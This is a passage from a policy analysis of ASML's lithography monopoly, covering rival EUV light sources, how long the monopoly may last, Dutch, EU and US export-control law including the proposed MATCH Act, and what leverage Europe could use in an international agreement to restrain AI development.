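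Several American start-ups want to replace the tin droplets. The best known, xLight, is building a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator sends electrons between alternating magnets at nearly the speed of light, and the electrons give off light as they swerve. TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026) cites an estimate that a kilowatt of EUV light would take 0.7 megawatts of electricity this way, against 4.4 megawatts with tin. The laser would also produce no tin debris. But it is too big for an ordinary chip factory, and xLight expects to have only a working prototype by 2028.

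The US Commerce Department plans to invest up to $150 million in xLight and take a stake (van Gerven, 2025, *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*). xLight is developing an EUV light source that could be fitted to machines from ASML or other makers, according to TrendForce. If it succeeds, it might replace one part of ASML's machine and leave the rest of the monopoly intact. Elon Musk has expressed interest in free-electron lasers for Terafab, a planned chip factory, but the factory would still need optics and control systems of the kind ASML provides.

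X-ray lithography is more ambitious. The start-up Substrate is pursuing it, and xLight is aiming for wavelengths as short as 2 nm, which is in the X-ray range. Shorter wavelengths could print finer features, but the mirrors in today's machines reflect 13.5 nm light and would be useless at 2 nm, so a manufacturer would need new optics as well as a new light source. Substrate, xLight and a third start-up, Tau Systems, were all still developing their sources in early 2026.

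These companies will also have to compete with the machines ASML is selling by the time their own are ready. TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output* (2026) reports that ASML expects each machine to process about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade, 50% more than its current model.

### Whether using the monopoly destroys it

In *The Limits of Leverage*, Guy Ward-Jackson compares a chokepoint to a bee sting: "you can use it, but then you lose it". A cut-off pushes the buyer to develop a substitute, so the owner will hesitate to use the chokepoint, which makes the threat less believable. Ward-Jackson adds that ASML would lose knowledge as well as revenue by cutting off a customer, because it sells to very few and improves its machines by working closely with them.

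The point about customers is weak for China. Ward-Jackson lists China among the buyers of EUV machines, but ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one there. The point is stronger for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, because ASML learns from factories in those countries.

The think tank ORF Middle East also takes the Shenzhen prototype as a sign that export controls can speed up China's self-reliance. It proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India develop a rival EUV machine together, so that they don't depend on a supply chain that others control. Some Europeans share the worry about China's self-reliance but favour looser export rules. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) reports the view that looser rules would let ASML win more of the Chinese market and face less pressure from its state-supported competitors.

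One reply is that customers and rivals have been trying to replace ASML anyway. Canon kept investing in nanoimprint although nobody had cut Japan off from ASML's machines, and the American government is funding xLight although American factories can buy as many EUV machines as ASML can deliver. A monopoly on a machine that costs around $250 million is reason enough to look for alternatives. It is harder to tell whether China would have done the same without the ban on EUV sales. Its recruitment drive for chip experts abroad began in 2019, a year after Washington started pressing the Dutch to block those sales, so the ban may well have prompted it. But one of Reuters's sources said the aim was to make advanced chips on machines built entirely in China, and a government with that aim would not drop it just because ASML was allowed to sell there.

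A ban helps Chinese lithography manufacturers by giving them customers. Chinese chipmakers still buy DUV machines from ASML wherever the rules allow, and China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. As long as they can get those machines, they have little reason to risk production on worse Chinese ones. But a ban denies Chinese engineers a complete, working EUV machine to study. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China down for years.

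On balance, Ward-Jackson's warning applies mainly to threats that nobody has carried out yet. China has never had access to EUV machines and is already doing what it can to replace them, so an AI agreement that kept the ban in place would give it little new incentive. Ending DUV sales and servicing would give it a much stronger incentive, just as its own DUV machines reach factories. A threat to withhold EUV machines from an American or Taiwanese factory would be newer still, and could lead projects like xLight to try to replace ASML rather than supplement it.

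### Whether the monopoly would outlast the negotiations

Nuclear diplomacy gives a rough idea of how long an AI agreement might take to negotiate and how long it might last. The final Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 came 20 months after an interim one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about five years from the first American and Soviet drafts in 1965 to its entry into force in 1970. The main limits in the Iran deal were to last 10 to 15 years, and the treaty had an initial term of 25 years.

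The table assumes that talks begin at the start of 2027. In the short estimate, China's first useful EUV machines arrive at the end of 2030, in line with what people close to the Shenzhen project expect. In the long estimate, they arrive at the end of 2036, the earliest date consistent with what the experts in Jo's article say.

| Agreement takes effect | Monopoly left, short estimate | Monopoly left, long estimate |
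|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029, after two years of talks | 2 years | 8 years |
| Start of 2032, after five years of talks | None | 5 years |

The monopoly would end before a ten-year agreement did in all of these cases. The shorter of the two estimates is less likely, because it assumes that the machine that makes the first working chips is ready for factory use. Epoch AI expects that Chinese-made advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive until after 2030.

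China's first EUV machines would not immediately give it many chips, however. Suppose it built five in the first year and 20 in the second, as it plans to do with DUV machines, and that they worked as fast as ASML's. Those 25 machines could support about 7 GW of AI chips a year, while the machines installed elsewhere by the start of 2027 could support nearly 50 GW a year using half their time. Slower Chinese machines would support much less, and China would probably need more than a year to increase production from five machines a year to 20.

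The monopoly could help limit the total supply of AI chips for several years after China builds its first EUV machine. It would also remain useful as leverage over states with no lithography programme of their own, unless China began selling them machines. It would help much less with an agreement to stop China from training even one frontier model, because China may be able to make enough chips for that with the DUV machines it already has.

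## How the Netherlands and the EU decide what ASML may export

The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a machine, mostly under rules set by EU law. Those rules would probably let it refuse EUV machines to Taiwan or South Korea for the sake of an AI agreement, as it already refuses them to China. It could not refuse exports to the United States unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, acted first.

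### From ASML's application to the minister's decision

The main Dutch rule on chipmaking equipment is in the government gazette, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It forbids companies to export advanced equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister for foreign trade. An application to send an immersion DUV machine to a Chinese factory would go through these steps:

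1. ASML can begin with a trial application, a *sondage*, to learn how the government is likely to decide. The tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has one form for trial and real applications.
2. ASML sends the real application to the head of Dutch Customs, naming the recipient, the end user and the final destination. Customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine.
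3. Officials assess the risk. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government listed the properties of the product, its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination among the things they examine.
4. The minister grants the licence, attaches conditions to it or refuses it. The Dutch IT site Computable quotes the foreign ministry as saying that the cabinet decides each case, so the rule is not an export ban.

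The cabinet can look at each application because there are so few. When the rule took effect, the government expected 24 initial applications and 20 a year after that.

Licence conditions mostly serve to ensure that a machine reaches its stated destination and that the buyer uses it as declared. The minister can withdraw a licence if ASML gave false information or broke the conditions. The minister can also withdraw it on grounds of national foreign and security policy, so a change of policy is enough even if ASML has done nothing wrong. Withdrawal stops only machines that have not yet been exported.

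The legal test comes from the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Article 15 requires member states to take into account "all relevant considerations" and names four kinds:

- treaties and other international commitments
- sanctions
- national foreign and security policy
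- the intended use, and the risk that someone diverts the goods.

The article does not say how to weigh them, which leaves the minister wide discretion. Before granting a licence, the Dutch authorities must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale. If one has, they must consult that state, but they may still grant the licence. A licence normally lasts up to two years.

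EU member states routinely block some dual-use exports. In 2024 they blocked 487 transactions and authorised exports worth €77.6 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

### How the Dutch list grew

EUV machines already needed a licence before 2023. The new rule's main effect on ASML was to add immersion DUV machines, which it picks out with a version of the Rayleigh criterion:

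MRF = 0.25 × λ / NA

The rule covers 193 nm machines with a "minimum resolvable feature size" (MRF) of 45 nm or less. A machine with air between lens and wafer cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so its MRF is at least 48 nm and the rule does not cover it. ASML's immersion lenses reach a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives an MRF of about 36 nm.

A second threshold separates newer immersion machines from older ones by overlay, the precision with which a machine lines up one pattern on top of the last. China's advanced chips depend on multiple patterning, which requires good overlay. The 2023 rule applied to machines with an overlay error of at most 1.50 nm.

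The government has amended the list three times since.

- In September 2024, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) raised the overlay threshold to 2.40 nm, which brought in older immersion machines. It took effect the day after publication.
- From April 2025, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added inspection machines, more equipment for depositing thin films, and software for designing DUV masks. It also covered any equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1 percent or more. A Chinese factory therefore can't freely expand by upgrading the immersion machines it already has.
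- In November 2025, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) took the best immersion machines off the Dutch list, because the EU had put them on its own. The older ones stayed.

The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the licence requirement was the Netherlands' own decision. However, the legal analysis *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures* says the Dutch acted at the US government's request.

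### What EU law adds

The Dual-Use Regulation lists goods for which every member state must require an export licence. The Commission updates the list, and the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, can block an update within two months.

For years the Commission could add little to the EU's dual-use control list that international export-control groups had not agreed first. The most important of these groups for chip equipment, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that in 2025 the Commission for the first time added items the groups had not agreed on, putting them in a separate "500" series. EU member states had endorsed these items, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. They include the best immersion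 machines.

Another update followed in November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* lists additions for EUV lithography, EUV masks and the deposition of the metals molybdenum and ruthenium. The Netherlands had controlled some equipment for depositing those metals since April 2025, and the best immersion machines since September 2023. In both cases it acted alone and the EU followed about two years later, so the Netherlands would probably also be the first to adopt a new control for an AI agreement.

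The Dutch list is based on Article 9, which lets a member state control, for reasons of public security or human rights, goods that are not on the common list, as long as it tells the Commission and the other member states. The Commission publishes these national lists together. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the most recent compilation appeared in July 2026.

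Article 10 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets member states use one another's national control lists. This matters for second-hand machines because the Dutch rule applies only to exports from the Netherlands. A German factory that sold an older immersion machine to China would not need a Dutch licence, but Germany could require its own by citing the Dutch list and telling the seller that the machine might be used in ways that threaten public security or human rights. Germany is not obliged to do this, even though China's EUV project uses parts from second-hand ASML machines.

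The Commission is evaluating the whole regulation. It took comments from July to October 2026, according to its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. The evaluation is meant to identify shortcomings, and any proposal to change who grants licences would come later.

### Whether the law allows refusals for the sake of AI restraint

The answer depends on the product and on where it is going.

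| Export | Permission needed now | What a refusal aimed at AI restraint would require |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machine to China, Taiwan or South Korea | Dutch licence | No change, if the government can justify it as foreign and security policy |
| EUV machine to the United States | EU general licence, open to all exporters | The Commission removes the US, or the machines, from the general licence; the Dutch then refuse |
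| Older immersion DUV machine to any country outside the EU | Dutch licence under the national list | No change, if danger from AI counts as public security; otherwise a new ground in Article 9 |
| Work by ASML engineers on machines already abroad | Usually none | Parliament and the Council widen Article 8 |

The minister may refuse to license goods on the EU list, such as EUV machines, for reasons other than military use or human rights. The four considerations in Article 15 are only examples, and one of them, "foreign and security policy", is broad enough to include a policy of restraining dangerous AI. If the Netherlands had ratified an AI treaty, a refusal would have a stronger legal basis, because the treaty's obligations would fall under the first consideration and the minister would have to take them into account.

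The law gives less support to refusing exports to win something in return, such as guaranteed access to American models. The government could call this foreign policy, but a court might decide that the aim was economic. American law leaves more room for economic aims. ECFR's *The power of control* notes that the US export control act of 2018 explicitly includes technological leadership and a stronger industrial base among its aims.

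For goods that are only on the Dutch list, the government must justify export restrictions on grounds of public security or human rights. In the notes to the 2023 rule, public security is a broad category that covers advanced weapons and "other, significant implications" in the long term for the security of the Netherlands and its allies. A government that believed uncontrolled AI development endangered the public could use the same grounds, but it would need evidence that the machines in question added to the danger.

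A general licence called EU001 lets European companies send most listed goods to a few close partners, including the United States and Japan, without applying for a licence for each sale. Taiwan and South Korea are not among them. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the quantum industry was still asking the EU to add South Korea. ASML therefore needs a Dutch licence to supply TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea, and the minister has the same power to refuse that licence as one for a buyer in China.

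The Dutch cannot exclude American buyers from EU001 at will. They can bar a company from using the licence only if they reasonably suspect that the company cannot comply with it or with export control law. The Commission can remove a country, and has done so once. It removed Russia in May 2022, about ten weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). An urgent removal takes effect at once, but the Commission must undo it if Parliament or the Council objects. Removing the United States would be a far larger step, and governments that depend on American protection would probably object.

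The Dutch may have more say over old machines bound for the United States than over new ones. The older immersion machines are on the national list and need a Dutch licence for every destination outside the EU, unless the Dutch have issued their own general licence. The best immersion machines and EUV machines are on the EU list, so they fall under EU001, the EU's general authorisation for exports to the United States and certain other countries.

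The law is weakest on servicing, although withholding it is probably Europe's most powerful threat. Article 8 requires a licence for technical assistance only in connection with a few uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. It exempts the minimum work needed to install, run and repair a machine that had an export licence. It also applies only to people and companies based in the EU or working from there, so a Taiwanese engineer employed by an ASML subsidiary in Taiwan appears to fall outside it.

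Spare parts and software count as exports, and so does technical knowledge, even when an engineer explains it over the phone. The Dutch government could therefore still do a lot of damage by refusing licences for them. The local engineers could keep working, but only with the parts and knowledge they already had. For machines in the United States, the EU's general export authorisation, EU001, would again limit the government's ability to block exports.

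### Germany's hold through Zeiss and TRUMPF

EU law makes it difficult for Germany to stop ASML's production by itself, even though every EUV machine contains mirrors from Zeiss and a laser from TRUMPF, both German companies. Their deliveries to ASML's factory in the Netherlands aren't exports, and goods generally move freely inside the EU.

The Dual-Use Regulation allows controls on deliveries between member states for a short list of especially sensitive goods, and for goods whose final destination is known to lie outside the EU, provided nobody processes them in the receiving state first. ASML builds the mirrors and lasers it receives from Germany into a new machine, which almost certainly counts as processing. To block a delivery, Germany would have to invoke the general exception for public security in the EU treaties and justify withholding the parts from an ally and fellow member state.

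Germany has more control over spare parts. If Zeiss or TRUMPF sells a replacement directly to a factory in Taiwan, the German authorities decide on the licence. If ASML is the exporter but the part is in Germany, the Dutch authorities must consult the German authorities before granting an individual licence, and a German objection within 10 working days binds them. This veto does not apply to exports to the United States or the other EU001 countries.

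Germany could also briefly hold up a finished machine that leaves the EU through a German airport. It would need grounds to suspect that the Dutch had overlooked relevant information or that circumstances had changed. If the Dutch stood by their licence, Germany would have to release the machine, normally within 10 working days and at most within 30.

In all other cases, Germany can only ask the Dutch to refuse or revoke a licence, as any member state may do on the grounds that its own essential security interests are at stake. The two governments then talk for up to 10 working days, but the Dutch remain free to decide.

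Germany's legal power therefore does little to stop exports of new machines, but it could be important for an embargo on parts. If Germany kept licensing direct sales of mirrors and lasers, buyers could still get those parts despite a Dutch embargo. An AI agreement that relied on withdrawing support would therefore need a commitment from Germany as well as the Netherlands.

### Whether to pool export control at EU level

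*Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), from the think tank Bruegel, argues for more EU control over exports. It recommends that Europe stop trying to make all its own chips and concentrate on being a supplier that others cannot do without, with export control as an important part of that strategy. If the EU made the decisions, the harm from foreign retaliation would be spread across its members, and an outside power would gain less by pressuring one of them.

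Bruegel's account of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, shows how exposed a single state can be to retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government froze the company's assets because it was moving know-how to China. China then blocked exports to the EU of the chips Nexperia packages in China. European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

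But pooling the decision might not have produced a firmer response, because the carmakers' home governments would have had a say and some would have wanted to give in sooner. Pooling protects a small state from being singled out, but it also gives a foreign government more governments to pressure.

Bruegel itself points out two practical obstacles. Export control depends on intelligence, which national services hold, and on close knowledge of the companies, which Brussels often lacks.

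The legal obstacle to pooling export licensing is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Pooling would not necessarily need unanimity, because the Dual-Use Regulation rests on the EU's power over trade, and Parliament and a qualified majority of governments could amend it. Governments would still dispute whether a trade law can limit their control over security decisions. According to ECFR, the negotiations that led to the 2021 regulation were difficult and took five years, and they left licensing with the member states. Another five years of negotiations would use up much of the time that ASML's monopoly is likely to last.

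The EU would need unanimity to impose an embargo as a sanction, as it has against Russia. Any one government could therefore block it, including one with close ties to the target. Majority voting would remove that veto, but the Dutch could then be outvoted on the exports of their most valuable company.

Bruegel's compromise borrows from the EU's system for screening foreign investment. Member states would still decide, but they would share information, consult each other and receive the Commission's opinion on cases that affect several countries. The Dual-Use Regulation already requires states to report refusals and consult on identical sales, so the compromise would mainly add the Commission's opinion and earlier discussion of approvals as well as refusals. *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures* goes less far and treats the present division of powers as sufficient,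 provided member states inform the Commission and coordinate.

The present division of powers may be good enough for enforcing an AI agreement, because a single minister can refuse a licence faster than 27 governments can agree on one. It works less well for bargaining, because the EU cannot promise other countries that the Dutch will grant or refuse licences. Bruegel's compromise would not change that, since the Commission's opinion would not be binding. The Dutch government could make its partners a political promise to use its licensing power as they jointly decide, perhaps in return for a share of ASML's losses and a guarantee that any rights gained go to all of them. This would require no change in the law, but a later Dutch government could break the promise.

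### ASML's view of state direction

ASML has some influence over the rules that bind it. The government involved the industry in preparing the 2024 and 2025 amendments, according to their notes. Officials probably need its help to set thresholds such as an overlay of 2.40 nm. The government also put the 2024 amendment into force within a day to limit the harm to the industry.

ASML is sceptical about governments using chips as a source of power. Its chief executive, Fouquet, argues that no region controls enough of the supply chain to do so. If he is right, a revised European Chips Act built on Bruegel's idea of indispensability would give Europe less influence than Bruegel hopes. Fouquet has a commercial reason to take this view, since China provided 33 percent of ASML's sales in 2025 and new restrictions put sales at risk. But ASML is also well placed to judge how much its machines depend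 on suppliers outside Europe.

The government can refuse a licence without ASML's consent, but it needs the company's cooperation to do more than that, because export law only allows it to stop sales. Neither the Dutch rule nor the Dual-Use Regulation lets a government order ASML to build more machines, supply a particular customer or put European factories first in the queue.

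## How the United States can control ASML's exports

American law can stop ASML from selling a machine to almost any buyer, whether or not the Dutch government agrees, but it can't make ASML deliver a machine that the Dutch government has refused to license. Europe therefore can't credibly threaten to sell China machines that the United States wants withheld. It could withhold machines from American chipmakers and their suppliers, but only if it could withstand American retaliation.

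### American parts and American research

ASML has "significant production in the US", Joris Teer of the EU's security studies institute, EUISS, told the Financial Times. Its subsidiary in San Diego, California, builds its EUV light sources, and another in San Jose develops electron-beam tools that find tiny defects in wafers. ASML's largest research base outside Europe is in Wilton, Connecticut. Dylan says the whole system also relies on chips that American companies design with American software.

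A light source shipped from ASML's San Diego factory to its headquarters in Veldhoven is an American export, even though it stays within the company. The US government could require a licence for the shipment, or allow it only on condition that the finished machine does not reach certain buyers.

ASML also owes part of its EUV technology to American research. The US Department of Energy funded work on EUV until Congress cut the money in 1996, and Intel then set up a consortium, EUV-LLC, to continue it. In 1998 ASML and Zeiss started a European consortium, which merged with the American one a year later. Intel supported the merger because it wanted more suppliers of EUV machines. ASML received a licence to make them, and two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence and owned the Wilton site. The purchase left ASML as the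 only lithography company with access to the American patents.

Dylan writes that ASML still makes EUV machines under the Department of Energy's licence. Patents normally last 20 years from filing, so those from the 1990s should have expired. The licence therefore probably gives Washington less power today than the factory in San Diego does.

### How American rules reach a machine in Veldhoven

American export law mainly covers goods that leave the United States, but two rules extend it to goods made abroad. Suppose ASML wants to send an NXT:1980i, one of its older immersion DUV machines, from Veldhoven to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

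1. American officials ask where the machine is going and what the buyer will do with it. American rules restrict equipment for advanced chip production in China, so this sale needs a closer look.
2. They work out how much of the machine is American. The de minimis rule divides the value of the controlled American parts and software by the price of the whole machine. The usual threshold for China is 25 percent. If a €60 million machine contained €6 million of such parts, the share would be 10 percent and the rule would not apply.
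3. For this model, Washington lowered the threshold. In October 2023 it set the limit at zero for immersion machines with an overlay error above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, if they were going to advanced chip production. After that, one controlled American part was enough.
4. If ASML removed every American part, officials could still use the foreign direct product rule. It covers foreign goods made with American technology or software, including goods from a factory whose main equipment is itself a product of that technology.
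5. If either rule applies, ASML needs a licence from the US Commerce Department as well as the Dutch one.
6. Washington can give up its claim when the exporting country has equivalent controls. The Dutch brought their list into line in September 2024, and the American zero threshold then stopped applying to shipments from Veldhoven.

In December 2024 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to apply its export controls to ASML machines re-exported from third countries. A Chinese factory therefore can't legally avoid the controls by buying the same model second-hand in a country that has no such controls.

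Although ASML is Dutch, it has strong reasons to obey these rules. American penalties include fines of up to twice the value of the sale, prison for individuals, and a ban on exporting controlled American goods. A ban that covered ASML's American subsidiaries would stop them from shipping light sources to its factory in Veldhoven.

### Blocking a sale and compelling one

Suppose the European Commission removes the United States from the EU's general licence, and the Dutch government then refuses to license the export of an EUV machine that an American factory has ordered. The US government's approval of the sale would not replace the missing Dutch licence. Any government with jurisdiction over the machine can block its export, but none can make the others allow it.

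The United States can compel more on its own territory. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put certain orders first. A president could probably use it to direct ASML's American subsidiaries to supply American factories with spare parts from their stock and to keep their engineers working at those factories. The president could also direct ASML's San Diego factory to put American customers first, but the light sources made there can't print chips without German mirrors and the rest of the machine.

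Beyond that, Washington would have to pressure the Dutch until they changed their minds. It could, for example, block shipments of light sources to ASML, but ASML could not then finish EUV machines for anyone, including the American factory Washington was trying to supply.

American export rules can block ASML's sales but can't compel them, which affects what Europe can offer or threaten in an AI agreement. ECFR's idea of trading lithography exports for compute or access to frontier models is weak if the implied threat is that Europe will otherwise sell to China, because Washington can block those sales. For the same reason, Europe couldn't promise China machines as a reward for restraint without American consent. But if an agreement also limited the United States, Europe could refuse to supply American factories that broke it.

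Dutch cooperation in restricting exports to China is still useful to the United States. The Dutch government licenses each shipment and knows ASML's business well, and a voluntary embargo spares the United States a dispute with its allies. But the United States could block the exports without Dutch help, so it will offer less in return for that help than it would if it depended on it.

### What the MATCH Act would change

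The Commerce Department can currently override allies by extending American controls to ASML's machines, but it doesn't have to. The proposed MATCH Act would require it to do so whenever an ally failed to match American controls by a deadline.

The House version of the MATCH Act dates from 2 April 2026 and the Senate version from 13 April. Both have sponsors from both parties. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

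The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with the substitute text offered in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match American controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension, once only | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
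| Treatment of licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| American content that brings in a foreign machine | Any | Any that is itself controlled |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

News reports in November and December still gave the deadline as 150 days. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026 with that deadline, the Dutch would have until about the end of May 2027.

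The Senate bill would cover all immersion DUV machines and apply to all of China, not only to factories that make advanced chips. It would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China. It would also bar exports to Chinese makers of chip equipment, which could make it harder for China to build its own lithography machines.

Both versions cover foreign goods containing chips that are presumed to be made with American technology, software or equipment. Almost any machine with electronics contains such chips, so ASML could not avoid the controls by replacing its American suppliers.

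The controls on servicing may be the bigger change. The bill defines servicing as work done in person or remotely, including installation, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting. EU law requires no licence for most of this work, so the Dutch would have to write new rules to satisfy Washington. If they did not, the United States would impose its own licence requirement. The House text suggests one way to do this, through an existing American rule against dealing in illegally exported goods.

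IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese factories have more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines. Without servicing, if 1 percent of them failed permanently each month, China would lose about 34 in the first year; at 3 percent, it would lose about 92. Aishengna, the Chinese manufacturer, plans to make about 20 immersion machines in 2027, so even at the lower rate China would lose machines faster than Aishengna could replace them. Both rates are illustrative, and Chinese engineers may be able to keep failures below them.

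The United States would lift its controls on a country that adopted equivalent ones. If that country later weakened them, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days of finding that this had happened. A Dutch government could therefore no longer bargain with its DUV policy. An AI agreement that eased controls on China in return for limits on Chinese AI might also require Congress to change the law.

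#### The sponsors' case

The sponsors mainly argue that allied machines let China make the AI chips that American controls are meant to deny it. According to IO+, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, overstates China's dependence on these purchases when he says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". China already has many machines and has begun to make its own. But its advanced chip production relies on ASML's machines, so a ban on sales and servicing would probably slow it for some years.

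John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says limiting sales to China would benefit ASML in the long run, because Beijing will otherwise use the machines to build an industry that pushes ASML out of the market. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, disagrees, saying that limits would make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. Both could be partly right, because Chinese manufacturers are already trying to replace ASML and a ban would help them.

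Some in Washington also doubt that existing controls work. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of its EUV machines may have reached China. ASML denied it and, according to Casteels, said it could account for every installed machine using remote data.

#### Status in December 2026

Supporters tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), the vote would probably take place in mid-December, and the measure had almost no chance of failing while it was tied to defence spending.

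On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, found the proposed law affecting ASML too broad and thought it might not make it into the defence bill. Congress might then take it up again in 2027. Gallego still expected enough support to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China, and possible smuggling of Nvidia chips has increased support for tighter rules. A delay would give the Dutch time to seek changes, but American pressure on them would continue.

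### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch object to the MATCH Act mainly because it would take the decision about ASML's exports away from them. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied in Washington in June and told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Parliament also wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead that Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

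New U.S. restrictions could also reduce ASML's revenue from China. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) puts that revenue at €27 billion over three years. According to IO+, up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk. JPMorgan expects a smaller effect, a 10 percent cut in ASML's 2028 revenue, according to a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

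Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany also has its own industrial interest, through Zeiss and TRUMPF. According to a European official whom 葉 cites, the White House answered European complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress. That makes a deal harder, because the officials Europe normally negotiates with say the decision isn't theirs.

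The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels is preparing for a possible trade confrontation. Two EU laws could help in such a confrontation.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act fits that description closely, because under it the United States would impose its own controls unless the Dutch adopt stricter ones. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and public contracts, or export restrictions, and a qualified majority of governments is enough to find that coercion has taken place. The EU might therefore be able to withhold machines from the United States without the unanimity that sanctions need. But examining whether there has been coercion normally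 takes up to four months on its own, and governments that rely on American protection might not vote for it.

The EU's 1996 Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the list, but ASML would then face penalties in Europe if it complied with the act and in the United States if it didn't. The EU used the statute against renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. ASML would probably comply with American law too, given how much it depends on its San Diego operations.

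ASML may face a similar conflict with Chinese law. According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 under which a foreign company risks severe punishment if it breaches a contract to obey another country's sanctions. China might also tighten its limits on exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States.

### What each side could withhold

If a dispute over ASML grew, either side could use measures beyond chip equipment. The table lists the main options. Its timings are rough and draw on the earlier estimate that finished chips come a year after a machine is delivered.

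| Step | First to suffer | Time before it hurts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bars light sources for machines going to chosen buyers | ASML and those buyers | Months | Encourages ASML to replace American parts |
| US stops all light sources | ASML | Months | Halts new EUV machines for American factories too |
| US cuts cloud services or AI models | European firms and governments | Days | Drives customers to other suppliers |
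| US weakens security guarantees | European states, especially near Russia | Immediate loss of confidence | Damages America's own alliances |
| Europe refuses new machines to US factories | Chipmakers in the US | About a year | Needs the Commission to act |
| Europe refuses new machines to Taiwan and South Korea as well | Nvidia and its American customers | About a year | Costs ASML most of its EUV sales and harms uninvolved countries |
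| Europe withholds parts and servicing | Factories that use the machines | Weeks to months | EU law covers parts but hardly any local work |

If Europe blocked sales of ASML's machines only to factories in the United States, it would lose little money, because ASML could sell the machines to other customers in its queue. The block would hurt American plans to make leading chips at home, but American AI companies would lose little at first because TSMC would go on making Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

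To hurt American AI companies badly, Europe would have to stop ASML's deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea too. The Netherlands already has the licensing powers to do that. On the earlier estimates, a worldwide halt in deliveries from the start of 2027 would leave AI chip production about 20 percent lower by the start of 2029 than it would be without the halt. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so it would bear most of the loss.

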